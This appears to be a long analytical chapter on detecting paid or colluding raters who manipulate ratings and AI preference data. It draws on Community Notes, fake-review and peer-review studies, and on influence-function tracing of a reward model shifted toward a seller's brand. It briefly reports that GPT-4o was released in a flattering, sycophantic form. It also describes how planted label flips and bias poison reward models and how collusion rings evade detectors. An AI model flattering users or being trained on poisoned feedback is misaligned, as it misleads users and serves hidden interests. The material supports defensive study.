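### Manufactured agreement

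*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small group can fake agreement between opposing sides. The researchers include members of the network's Community Notes team. An attacker's accounts first rate ordinary notes so that the algorithm places the accounts at different points on the political scale. They then all rate one chosen note helpful, which looks like agreement among people who normally disagree.

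In a simulation on the public data, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes reached positions across most of the viewpoint scale. Using real notes, Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold. The figure was 7% if the accounts could reach only the viewpoints achieved in the simulation. The method could not lift any note that the algorithm had clearly rated unhelpful over the threshold. The estimated cost for one note was about $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month each.

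They also found that a "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. If everyone who has rated a note is on one side of the scale and likes it, a low rating from someone further out on the same side makes the fitted line steeper, which can raise the point where it crosses the middle of the scale.

The shopping company would face this problem even without a sophisticated attacker. X's paid raters judge everything else honestly, so a factorisation of their ratings would probably place them across the usual range of tastes. Their support for X would then look like agreement among people with different tastes.

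### Safeguards outside the core algorithm

Neither study shows how easily someone could manipulate the live system. Truong and colleagues describe only the factorisation and the filter for unreliable raters, while Selvam and colleagues deliberately limit their analysis to the factorisation. The live system has several further protections:

- It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, a method that the next section examines, and can discard their ratings.
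- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it must collect more ratings before it can appear.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale.

The first two make it harder to reuse the same accounts on many notes. The third adds little protection against manufactured agreement, because the attacker has already placed accounts on both sides.

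The network has also introduced a safeguard from the 2026 study that restores some of the protection of random assignment. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but the system also asks some of them to rate particular notes. It then recalculates the note's score from these requested ratings alone and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If the system asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. That figure comes from the study's cost model, not from experience with real attackers, and a well-funded campaign could still afford it.

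## Finding suppliers who act together

Collusion undermines the agreement-based methods in the previous section, but it leaves evidence. Accounts that work for the same seller tend to rate the same items, often at the same times or from the same devices. Once the company has found such a group, it can test the members' votes together, which detects much weaker manipulation than testing raters one at a time.

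### Why sellers reuse the same accounts

Accounts cost money to create, steal or rent, so attackers use each one many times. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) studied fake "likes" on Facebook pages. They argue that Facebook's defences make it hard for an attacker to control many accounts, so the attacker has to use the same few accounts to like many pages.

Something similar happens when the reviewers are real people. For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, tracking about 23 groups at a time. Each group had about 16,000 members and received an average of 568 requests a day from sellers. A reviewer buys the product, posts a realistic five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The reviewers interviewed for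 *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) belonged to six such groups on average, with a range of one to 25.

Products with bought reviews have more reviewers in common than other products do, because their sellers all draw on the same small pool of people who write reviews for pay, while ordinary reviews come from millions of Amazon customers. Sellers have good reason to buy reviews, because manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that most of these products were poor.

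### From a list of ratings to a network

The company can build a network from its records in four steps:

1. Draw a point for each supplier and a point for each item.
2. Draw a line from each supplier to every item that supplier has rated.
3. For every two suppliers, count the items they have both rated.
4. Connect two suppliers directly if they share far more items than chance would produce, then look for groups in which nearly everyone is connected to everyone else.

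Suppose the company lets users choose which pairs of answers they judge. Two users who each pick 200 of the 20,000 pairs at random will share, on average,

200 × 200 / 20,000 = 2 pairs

Two users who each pick 200 of the 1,000 X pairs will share

200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 pairs

If the company connects any two users who judged at least 20 of the same pairs, it will almost certainly connect all 25 of the seller's users to each other, and no one else by chance. But honest users don't choose pairs at random either. If there were 1,000 pairs about ski equipment, any two skiers who judged only those pairs would also have about 40 in common. The overlap shows that users are interested in the same items, but not whether anyone is paying them.

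### FRAUDAR

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, introduced an influential method that works directly on the graph of users and items. It gives any set S of users and items a density score:

g(S) = total weight of the lines inside S / number of users and items in S

If every line had a weight of 1, a set of 20 accounts that all reviewed the same 20 products would score 400/40 = 10, while a thousand people who each reviewed two of 1,000 products would score 2,000/2,000 = 1.

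Popular products attract many reviews without paying for them, so FRAUDAR gives each line a weight of

1 / log(d + 5)

where d is the number of users connected to the item. With natural logarithms, a review of a product with ten reviews has a weight of 0.37, and a review of a product with 10,000 has a weight of 0.11.

There are far too many possible sets to check them all, so FRAUDAR starts with every user and item and removes the single user or item that contributes the least weight. It then recalculates the contributions and repeats until nothing is left. It returns the set that had the highest score along the way.

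This shortcut always finds a set that scores at least half as much as the best one. Every member of the best set contributes at least the set's own score, because removing a member that contributed less would raise the average. When the procedure first removes one of these members, the others are all still there, so the removed member still contributes at least that much. So does everything else that remains, because the procedure always removes the smallest contributor. Adding up these contributions counts every line twice, once from each end, so the set just before that removal must score at least half the best possible score.

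FRAUDAR also guarantees that a group's score does not fall when its dishonest accounts add camouflage, which is innocent activity meant to make them look normal. If a paid reviewer also reviews 100 honest products, those reviews lie outside the group, and the weights of the reviews inside it depend only on how popular the target products are. If the weights depended on how active each user was, a paid reviewer could lower them by reviewing more products. The guarantee does not cover honest reviews of the target products, which make those products more popular and so reduce the weights.

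Hooi and colleagues ran FRAUDAR on 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009. It found a group of 4,031 accounts following 4,313 others, with 68% of possible connections present. They then inspected a sample of profiles without knowing which ones FRAUDAR had flagged. Of the followers in the group, 57% looked fraudulent or had been deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers. This is good evidence that the group as a whole was suspicious, though it does little to show that any one member was fraudulent.

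FRAUDAR would not pick out X's users in the shopping data. The 25 users are connected to the 1,000 X pairs by 5,000 lines, which gives an unweighted score of 5,000/1,025, or 4.9. The whole dataset, with 500 users and 20,000 pairs, scores 100,000/20,500, also 4.9. Weighting by popularity pushes the X group below the whole dataset, because honest users judge the X pairs too. If all 25 users had judged the same 200 X pairs, they would have scored 5,000/225, or 22. FRAUDAR is therefore better suited to product reviews, where many accounts rate one product, than to preference comparisons, where each pair gets only a few judgements. Counting the pairs that users share works in both cases.

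### Accounts that act at the same time

Timing can help separate paid accounts from people with a common interest. CopyCatch, a method Beutel and colleagues developed at Facebook, looks for a group of users who liked the same pages and whose likes for each page fall within a short period. The periods can differ from page to page, and a user who matches on most of the pages still counts.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) extended this idea to other kinds of activity in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. Their system, SynchroTrap, matches actions by two accounts if they involve the same target or internet address and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts over a week is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions they took in total. SynchroTrap then groups similar accounts and flags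 any group above a set size.

In one month at Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap, a system that looks for accounts acting together, flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists inspected a random sample and judged over 99% of them malicious, but this does not measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together because they rent machines for limited periods and their customers set deadlines. In one campaign, 450 accounts uploaded spam photos for diet pills from a few IP addresses. Attackers can avoid detection by spreading the work out, but this reduces how much they can do.

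The company has to treat shared equipment differently from shared items. Ban and Duan (2018), in *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs*, point out that having many connections makes a product less suspicious but an internet address more so. Their method therefore gives less weight to popular products and more weight to heavily shared addresses and devices. This could implicate honest annotators who share an address because they work in the same office, so the company should find out where its contractors' staff work before it flags anyone.

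### Amazon products that buy reviews

Studies of fake reviews have usually lacked a reliable list of which reviews are fake. Sherry He and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying products whose sellers buy reviews, rather than the fake reviews themselves. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants randomly sampled about 1,500 products advertised in Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. For comparison, the team chose 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same search results.

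The researchers connected any two products with reviewers in common and measured each product's place in the network in four ways. The two most useful measures were the clustering coefficient, which is how often a product's neighbours are also connected to each other, and eigenvector centrality, which is high when a product's neighbours are themselves well connected. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

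| Information used | Accuracy | Buyers correctly identified | Other products correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four network measures | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| The two best network measures | 81.2% | 78.7% | 83.2% |
| Ratings, timing and other review data | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

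The network measures beat the ratings and timing data by only one percentage point, but they are harder to fake, which is the better reason to use them. A seller can ask for different wording or spread reviews over several weeks, but cannot easily find reviewers who don't also work for other sellers.

These figures would be worse in an ordinary catalogue, because products with bought reviews made up more than a third of the sample. If only 5% of products bought reviews, the network classifier would correctly flag about 40 of every 1,000 products and wrongly flag about 153. Its precision would be about 21%, which is good enough for choosing which products to investigate but not for penalising them.

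He and colleagues also tested whether a platform could find these products without knowing any buyers in advance. They sorted all of the roughly 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, which had 11 million reviews, into 20 groups by their network measures and other review data. Two of the groups held only 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. However, the classifier they had already trained had identified those suspected buyers using many of the same measures. The result therefore shows that suspected buyers cluster together, but does not independently confirm that they bought reviews.

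*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, a working paper by Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues dated 2 June 2026, describes a more direct check that uses only public data to look for suspicious bursts of reviews and the reviewers behind them. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts, 87 were for products that the researchers had separately seen in Facebook recruitment campaigns. The other 13 could be mistakes or campaigns that nobody observed. The method also found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers the researchers had observed, but that figure does not measure how many honest reviewers it flagged.

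In Amazon reviews collected in 2023, the method placed nearly a fifth of five-star reviews in networks that looked like organised recruitment. This is not the share of reviews that were fake, because an honest customer can review a product whose seller also buys reviews.

Networks are least informative about new products, which have few reviewers to connect. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) notes that thousands of products launch on Amazon every day and groups of fake reviewers can quickly dominate a product's first reviews.

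### Collusion rings that detectors miss

The strongest evidence against relying on these methods comes from academic peer review. Before a computer science conference assigns papers, reviewers usually "bid" on the ones they would like to review. Many reviewers have also submitted papers, so a group can bid on each other's work and then recommend it for acceptance. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several detectors, including FRAUDAR, could find rings like this planted in two datasets.

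In a dataset of real bids from a 2021 conference with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, FRAUDAR worked well on rings of at least 20 reviewers who made at least 80% of the possible bids on each other's papers. It failed completely on rings of 14, even when they made every possible bid. In the larger dataset, which had about 2,500 reviewers and artificial bids, it found only the most extreme rings. For rings of ten who bid on all of each other's papers, even the best detector's output overlapped with the true members by only 31% on average.

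In the first dataset, rings of 16 whose members made 80% of the possible bids went largely undetected. Ring members were assigned to review 30% of the ring's papers, and 54% of members had a paper reviewed by another member.

One reason the detectors missed rings is that honest specialists bid on each other's papers too. The larger dataset contained honest groups of four who had made every possible bid on each other's work. The detectors also missed rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size, because they have to compare groups of different sizes. Suppose every bid has a weight of 1, and a group's score is its total bid weight divided by its number of reviewers and papers. Ten colluders with one paper each, who all bid on each other's papers, score 90/20 = 4.5. A field of 100 honest reviewers and 100 papers, with 10% of the possible bids, scores 1,000/200 = 5, so a detector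 that looks for the highest score would choose the honest field.

Jecmen and colleagues caution that their datasets may not represent real conference bidding. They gave the detectors only bids, authorship and conflicts of interest, and suggest that other information, such as how well each paper matches a reviewer's expertise, might help. Detection from bids worked poorly in two later simulations. In *CABAL* (2026), detectors confused collusion with shared expertise, and stricter filtering of bids found only a small share of the colluders. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) found that four kinds of detector all performed poorly, especially when colluders chose partners who worked on similar topics.

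A small pool of paid reviewers is easy to spot among Amazon's many scattered customers. Such a group is harder to spot at a conference, which is already a small network of people with common interests. If the shopping company lets a few experts choose which pairs they judge, its data will look more like the conference's.

### When the company assigns the pairs

Random assignment protects the company from raters who seek out X, but it also removes the evidence they would leave by doing so. Two paid raters now share about two pairs, the same as any other two raters. The company has to look for other connections:

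- **Devices and addresses.** Several accounts log in from the same phone or computer.
- **Payment details.** The company pays several accounts through the same bank account or digital wallet.
- **Sign-up records.** Accounts joined within the same hour or came through the same referral.
- **Working hours.** Accounts start and stop together, or one always starts just after another stops.
- **Wording.** Raters explain their choices with the same unusual phrases.

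Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, couples share computers, and friends refer each other. Similar wording is probably the easiest sign to hide, since raters can ask a chatbot to rewrite their explanations.

These connections would be most useful against someone who rents dozens of annotators' accounts and runs them himself. They may not reveal 25 real people whom X's seller approached separately, each using their own account, computer and bank. The seller's payments connect these people, but the company can't see those payments.

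### Testing a group's votes together

Suppose the company does find that 25 raters share suspicious payment details. They have become more careful and now choose X only 80% of the time. A rule that flags raters who chose X ten times out of ten would catch only about three of them. Relaxing the rule to eight or more out of ten would catch about 17, along with 26 honest raters.

Together, the 25 raters cast 250 votes on the X pairs, and about 200 of them favour X. If they were honest, the company would expect 125, with a standard deviation of

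√(250 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.9

The result is (200 − 125)/7.9 ≈ 9.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance is not a realistic explanation, even if the company has tested thousands of groups.

Pooling also works if the group includes some innocent people. If the 25 paid raters belong to a group of 50, the group casts about 325 of its 500 votes for X instead of the expected 250, which is still 6.7 standard deviations too many. The company would know something was wrong with the group but not which half was responsible.

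The calculation treats each vote as independent, but honest raters may consistently like or dislike X. If their individual chances of choosing X typically differ from 50% by 20 percentage points, the standard deviation for 25 raters rises to about 12, and the original result falls to about 6 standard deviations. The company can allow for these differences by drawing thousands of random groups of 25 raters and checking how often a group favours X as strongly as the original 25 did. This check would not rule out a shared taste for X, which the raters might have if, for example, they all heard about the job from the same fan forum.

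The test is valid only if the company found the group without using its votes on X. Suppose all 500 raters were honest and the company picked the 25 who chose X most often. Those 25 would have given X about 205 of their 250 votes, which looks even more suspicious than the paid raters' result. The same problem arises if the company finds a group properly but then drops the members who didn't favour X.

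*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) rightly groups reviewers by research interests and affiliations before testing their scores. It then removes apparent bystanders from the most suspicious groups. If it uses the same scores to decide whom to remove, the remaining members will look more suspicious than they should. If the company has already used the votes on X to choose or trim a group, it can keep the list of members unchanged and repeat the test on X pairs those members have not yet judged.

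## Tracing a change in the model back to the feedback behind it

Careful raters who act alone may pass every test described so far. But X's seller gains nothing until the assistant recommends X more often, so the company has another chance to notice the manipulation after training. Before each release, it can check whether the assistant has changed in a way that benefits someone in its table of interests. If so, the company can trace the change back to the labels and suppliers that contributed most.

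### Comparing the new model with the old one

Bursztein advises comparing every newly trained classifier with the previous one to estimate how much has changed. A company can run the new model on live traffic while users still see the old model's output (a dark launch), give the new model to a fraction of users, or run both models on stored traffic.

Suppose the shopping company puts the same 1,000 questions to both versions of its assistant, and X and a rival brand are equally good answers to each. The old version recommends X about 500 times. If training reached the exact solution described earlier, the new version would recommend X about 730 times with a β of 0.1, an obvious change, but only about 550 times with a β of 0.5. The typical chance error in the difference between the two counts is about 22, so a rise of 50 is suspicious but not conclusive. With 5,000 questions, the same five-percentage-point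 rise would be five times the typical error.

Shifts are much harder to detect in ordinary traffic. If X is relevant to one question in 20, a random sample of 1,000 questions will include about 50 on X, and even the larger shift would change only about 12 answers. The company therefore needs a separate set of questions for each narrow interest in its table.

It still needs the curated release test described earlier. That test catches a model that recommends X when X is plainly wrong, while the comparison catches one that has started to break ties in X's favour.

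Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the company should train the old version twice to see how much the results differ by chance. It should also keep one old model as a fixed reference, because if the seller shifts the model by a percentage point every month, a comparison with last month's model will never show more than a point.

The flattering version of GPT-4o passed similar checks. According to OpenAI, the model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. It has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking launches over this kind of behaviour. The live test was a weak safeguard partly because OpenAI judges such tests in part by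 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. If X's seller controlled some of the users in a live test, their ratings would count in X's favour in both training and the test.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how well this test reveals bad labels. Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. He then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2-2B with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered comparisons. He trained 56 models in total, including those for some targeted experiments.

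Wu also measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. He estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger one required 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 2.5 points with 20%.

Like the accidental slips described earlier, random swaps shrink the gaps between answers without reversing them. If 70% of people prefer answer A and someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, the recorded preference falls to 58% and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32. A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

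Wu's abstract describes accuracy as virtually unchanged. That is fair for the smaller model at the point where its margin halves, but less fair when 30% of the labels are swapped. By then accuracy had fallen by 4.5 points, about a quarter of the roughly 17 points by which the model trained on clean labels beat guessing.

Which pairs have bad labels also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins, which Wu treats as the ambiguous ones, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the 30% with the highest margins left it largely intact.

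A corrupted reward model can also make later training look successful. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer each reward model scored highest, and evaluated the selected answers with a model trained on clean labels. When half the labels were swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones, yet the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of available answers grew. With a clean model for comparison, a standard statistical test detected 10% corruption in 64% of cases and 20% corruption every time. This is another reason for the shopping company to keep an old reference model, provided it predates the seller's campaign.

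Feedback manipulated to serve a narrow interest is even harder to detect than these swaps, which were all random or chosen by Wu. Neither answer is better in the X pairs, so the reward model will match honest test labels half the time whether or not it always favours X. If the test labels come from the same raters as the training data, always favouring X will raise its accuracy on those pairs to 52.5%.

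### What an influence score measures

Once the company knows that the assistant has shifted towards X, it could find the cause by retraining without each label in turn, but that would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. The company chooses some validation examples that represent the behaviour it wants, and calculates for each training label

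influence of label i = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on label i, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and gᵥ is the corresponding gradient for the validation examples. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters move, and its inverse converts a small change in one label's weight into the resulting change in the parameters. A positive score means that giving the label slightly more weight would increase the error on the validation examples, while a negative score means that it would reduce the error.

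The X pairs are simple enough to work out by hand if the model has only one parameter, the reward gap in favour of X, which training sets at 0.10. The model then expects people to choose X 52.5% of the time. A judgement for X has a gradient of 0.525 − 1 = −0.475, a judgement against X has a gradient of 0.525, and the Hessian is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249. If the validation examples come from a trusted set that splits evenly, their gradient is 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025. The scores are therefore

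- for X: −0.025 × (−0.475) / 0.249 = 0.048
- against X: −0.025 × 0.525 / 0.249 = −0.053

The scores correctly identify which judgements push the model towards X. However, all 2,625 judgements for X get the same score, and only 250 of them came from paid raters.

The result also depends on the validation examples. If the company used its ordinary raters' judgements instead of a trusted set, the validation gradient would be 0.525 − 0.525 = 0, and every label would score zero. Even a trusted set can mislead if it is small. With 100 trusted judgements, there is about a 31% chance that more than 52.5% favour X by luck, which would reverse every score and make the paid raters look the most helpful. With 1,000 trusted judgements, the chance is about 6%.

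### Finding planted bias in a reward model

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to preference data. (They are a different team from the one that simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena.) In each of two experiments, they planted a bias in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, then used the comparisons to train a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. In the first, they flipped 6.56% of labels to favour longer answers. In the second, they flipped 4.17% to favour answers that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored as more flattering.

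The exact calculation was infeasible because the Hessian would have had 42 million rows and columns, one for each entry in a label's gradient. The team therefore approximated it with DataInf, which inverts each example's contribution to the Hessian separately and averages the results, so that only products of gradients remain. They also compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, reversing the signs of about half of them at random, and summing them into 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves the products. Compression reduced the storage for 100,000 labels from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and the running time from 29 hours to about 11, with almost no loss of accuracy in finding the flipped labels. The shopping company also has 100,000 judgements, so the storage and computing time would be modest for a model of similar size.

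Min and colleagues looked for length bias using 2,629 validation examples in which people preferred the shorter answer, and for flattery using 171 in which people preferred the less flattering one. The table shows the share of unflipped labels that each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

| Method | False alarms, length | False alarms, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 33.6% | 51.1% |
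| Low confidence in the recorded choice | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| Uncertainty between the two answers | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Distance from the average validation example | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Flagging at random | 80% | 80% |

Influence functions were clearly the best of these, but their precision was still low. In the length experiment, catching 787 of the 984 flipped labels meant also flagging about 4,700 unflipped ones, so about 14% of the flagged labels were flipped. In the flattery experiment, the figure was about 6%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to pick the more helpful answer, also found fewer flipped labels than influence functions did at the same rate of false alarms. GPT-4o came fairly close in the length experiment, and newer models might do better.

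The choice of validation examples mattered as much as the method. A common measure of a detector is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than an unflipped one, which is 50% for guessing. For length bias, this chance was 80% with the examples above, but 62% with similar examples from another dataset. It fell to 20% when the validation examples were ones in which people had preferred the longer answer, meaning that flipped labels usually scored lower than unflipped ones. About 50 well-chosen examples worked almost as well as the full set.

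These validation examples all pointed the same way, so luck could not reverse the scores. In the calculation for the X pairs it could, which is why even 100 trusted judgements were too few. But a one-sided set makes every label favouring a longer answer look harmful, even when the longer answer is better. When Min and colleagues reversed the 9.84% of labels with the highest scores, the retrained model did better on the short-answer examples than a model trained on clean data, and worse on the long-answer ones. If the shopping company used only judgements against X, honest judgements in favour of X would also get high scores, even if the seller had paid nobody.

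Min and colleagues also tried their method on the original dataset, without planted flips. Four people, two of them from the research team, reviewed the 100 labels that scored highest for length bias, without knowing the original choices. They considered 47 wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. For flattery, the figures were 55 and 33. These labels are not known to have been manipulated, since nobody suggests that Anthropic's raters had a stake in long answers.

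*f-INE* (2025) tested a case closer to what a political group might want, planting biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion in a training set. It uses a statistical test to measure each example's influence, because influence scores vary from one training run to the next. For Biden, the 20% of examples with the highest scores contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for a competing method. The planted bias was strong, though, increasing negative answers about Biden by 40%.

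### Outliers, doubtful labels and internal features

Other methods look for unusual training examples instead of starting from a change in behaviour. Spectral signatures, a technique from research on backdoors in image classifiers, takes the model's internal representation of each example, finds the direction in which the representations vary most, and flags the examples that lie furthest along it. This works if the manipulated examples share something distinctive, such as a hidden trigger, that dominates the variation. X's paid raters judge the same answers as everyone else, so their examples aren't distinctive. The two distance methods in the table above rely on a related assumption and barely beat guessing, even though Min and colleagues chose the network layer that gave these methods their best results.

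Flagging labels to which the model assigns low probability assumes that the model hasn't learned to predict the bad ones. In the X pairs, it has learned to favour X. It gives a judgement for X a probability of 52.5% and a judgement against X 47.5%, so this method would flag the labels of honest raters who chose the other brand.

A third approach looks at what the model has learned to respond to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one with 16,384 features on reward models for safety. They kept 32 features that were much more active in either the chosen or the rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They then scored each comparison by how much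 more the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones.

An attacker could use the scores to choose which labels to reverse. Reversing the 5% of labels with the highest scores cut the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8 and left its score on ordinary chat about the same, while reversing a random 5% didn't harm safety. The scores helped only a little with cleaning the data. Removing the 4% of labels with the lowest scores raised the safety score to 94.2, and removing more didn't help further. Some sensible labels also got low scores. For example, one person asked how to poison the atmosphere in a story, and the rater rightly preferred writing advice to a refusal to help with poisoning, but one safety feature lowered the label's score for that choice.

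Shi and colleagues manipulated the data themselves and did not test whether their scores could find someone else's manipulation. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) comes closer. It uses the same kind of features to study backdoors in which one meaningless token reverses a model's preferences, but those backdoors were planted too. None of these methods has yet been tested on feedback known to come from an interested party. For the shopping company, a feature that responds to X would be useful mainly if the seller's raters favoured something less obvious than the brand name, and a general dictionary may not contain such a feature.

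### Adding up the scores of each supplier

Since a paid and an honest judgement for X get the same score, the company has to use its records of who made each one. It can add up the influence scores of each rater's labels:

- a paid rater, ten judgements for X: 10 × 0.048 = 0.48
- a typical honest rater, five for and five against: 5 × 0.048 − 5 × 0.053 = −0.03

Chance typically shifts an honest rater's total by about 0.16, so the paid raters stand out by about three times that amount. An honest rater who happened to choose X ten times would have the same total as a paid rater.

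In this small model, the total just counts how often someone chose X, which the ten-out-of-ten test did without any gradients. Influence scores are more useful when the company doesn't know what to count. For example, the seller might tell its raters to favour answers that praise a kind of zip that only X uses. The company would see the assistant recommending X more often, and could use the scores to trace the change to raters' judgements on answers that never mention X.

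Adding up the scores for all 200 of a rater's labels may hide the signal from the labels about X. The 190 unrelated labels should score close to zero, but the approximations introduce errors. If the typical error were 0.05 per label, the error in their total would be 0.05 × √190, or about 0.69, which is more than a paid rater's total score on X. *UTrace* (2024), a method for tracing poisoned data to the users who contributed it, therefore combines only the most relevant examples from each user. Every rater has some high scores by chance, so the company should add up the same number of top scores for each rater and compare the totals.

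The same addition works for agencies, devices or payment accounts, and it is easier if the company saves the compressed gradients during training. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) uses similar records for systems in which participants train on their own data and send only changes to the model to a server. The server stores those changes at intervals and consults them when someone later finds an input the model gets wrong.

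### Influence is not intent

An influence score estimates a label's effect on the model, not the rater's motive, so it cannot separate paid raters from sincere ones. Sincere thumbs-ups helped make GPT-4o flattering, and they might well have ranked near the top in a search for the cause.

A low score does not prove that a rater was honest either. The formula describes the effect of slightly changing the weight of one label in a model at the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface. Large neural networks do not meet that condition, and removing a whole group of labels can have a different effect from the sum of their scores. A bribed rater would also score low if his labels had no effect.

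Asking raters about their choices is an unreliable next step, because Wu found that people often fail to notice when their labels have been changed. He had 50 online workers compare pairs of AI answers and then explain some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers noticed only 9% of the swaps, and in 21% of cases their explanation drew on the content of the rejected answer. They saw only one answer while explaining, so they might have noticed more swaps if they had seen both. Still, if a contractor had altered labels after the raters submitted them, many raters would probably defend choices they never made. Showing a rater the original pair again, without the recorded choice, would be a better test.

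## Confirming a suspicion and sparing honest dissent

The tests described so far give the company a list of raters to investigate. Some of these raters, quite possibly most, will be honest. Before acting on the list, the company has to estimate how many of them were likely flagged correctly, and then gather new evidence about each one.

### What a flag is worth

In the earlier example, where careful paid raters choose X only 80% of the time, flagging anyone who chose X at least eight times out of ten flags about 17 of the 25 paid raters and 26 of the 475 honest ones. The precision is 17/43, or about 40%.

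That may seem low for a rule that flags 68% of paid raters and only 5.5% of honest ones. The reason is that honest raters outnumber paid ones by 19 to one:

precision = π × t / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of raters who are paid (the base rate), t is the share of paid raters the rule flags, and f is the share of honest raters it flags. The same rule would have a precision of 11% if the seller had paid only 5 of the 500 raters, and 76% if the seller had paid 100. If the seller had paid nobody, the rule would still flag about 27 raters, all of them honest.

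The total number of flags is more informative than any single flag, because the company can use it to estimate how many raters the seller has paid before it knows who they are. The company expected 27 flags and got 43, about three standard deviations more. If it is right that paid raters choose X 80% of the time, the 16 extra flags correspond to about 25 paid raters.

The flagged raters are not all equally suspicious either.

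| Times the rater chose X | Paid raters | Honest raters | Share who are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 7.5 | 20.9 | 27% |
| 9 out of 10 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 59% |
| 10 out of 10 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 85% |

Most of the false alarms come from people who barely met the threshold. These percentages all depend on the base rate, which the company will usually have to guess.

### Back-checks in Gujarat

The best evidence on back-checks, or independent second measurements, comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, 233 of which they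 randomly assigned to new rules:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers secretly back-checked a sample of them too. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

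Readings can cluster just below a limit without any false reporting, for example if plants clean up only as much as the law requires, or if the regulator set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. In either case the back-check readings would have clustered there too, but they did not. Across all pollutants, 29% of audits under the old system falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

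A single mismatch would have been weak evidence against an auditor, because the typical back-check in the new scheme took place ten days after the audit and a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But if auditors were honest, the second reading should be lower about as often as higher, whereas the errors in Gujarat heavily favored the plants.

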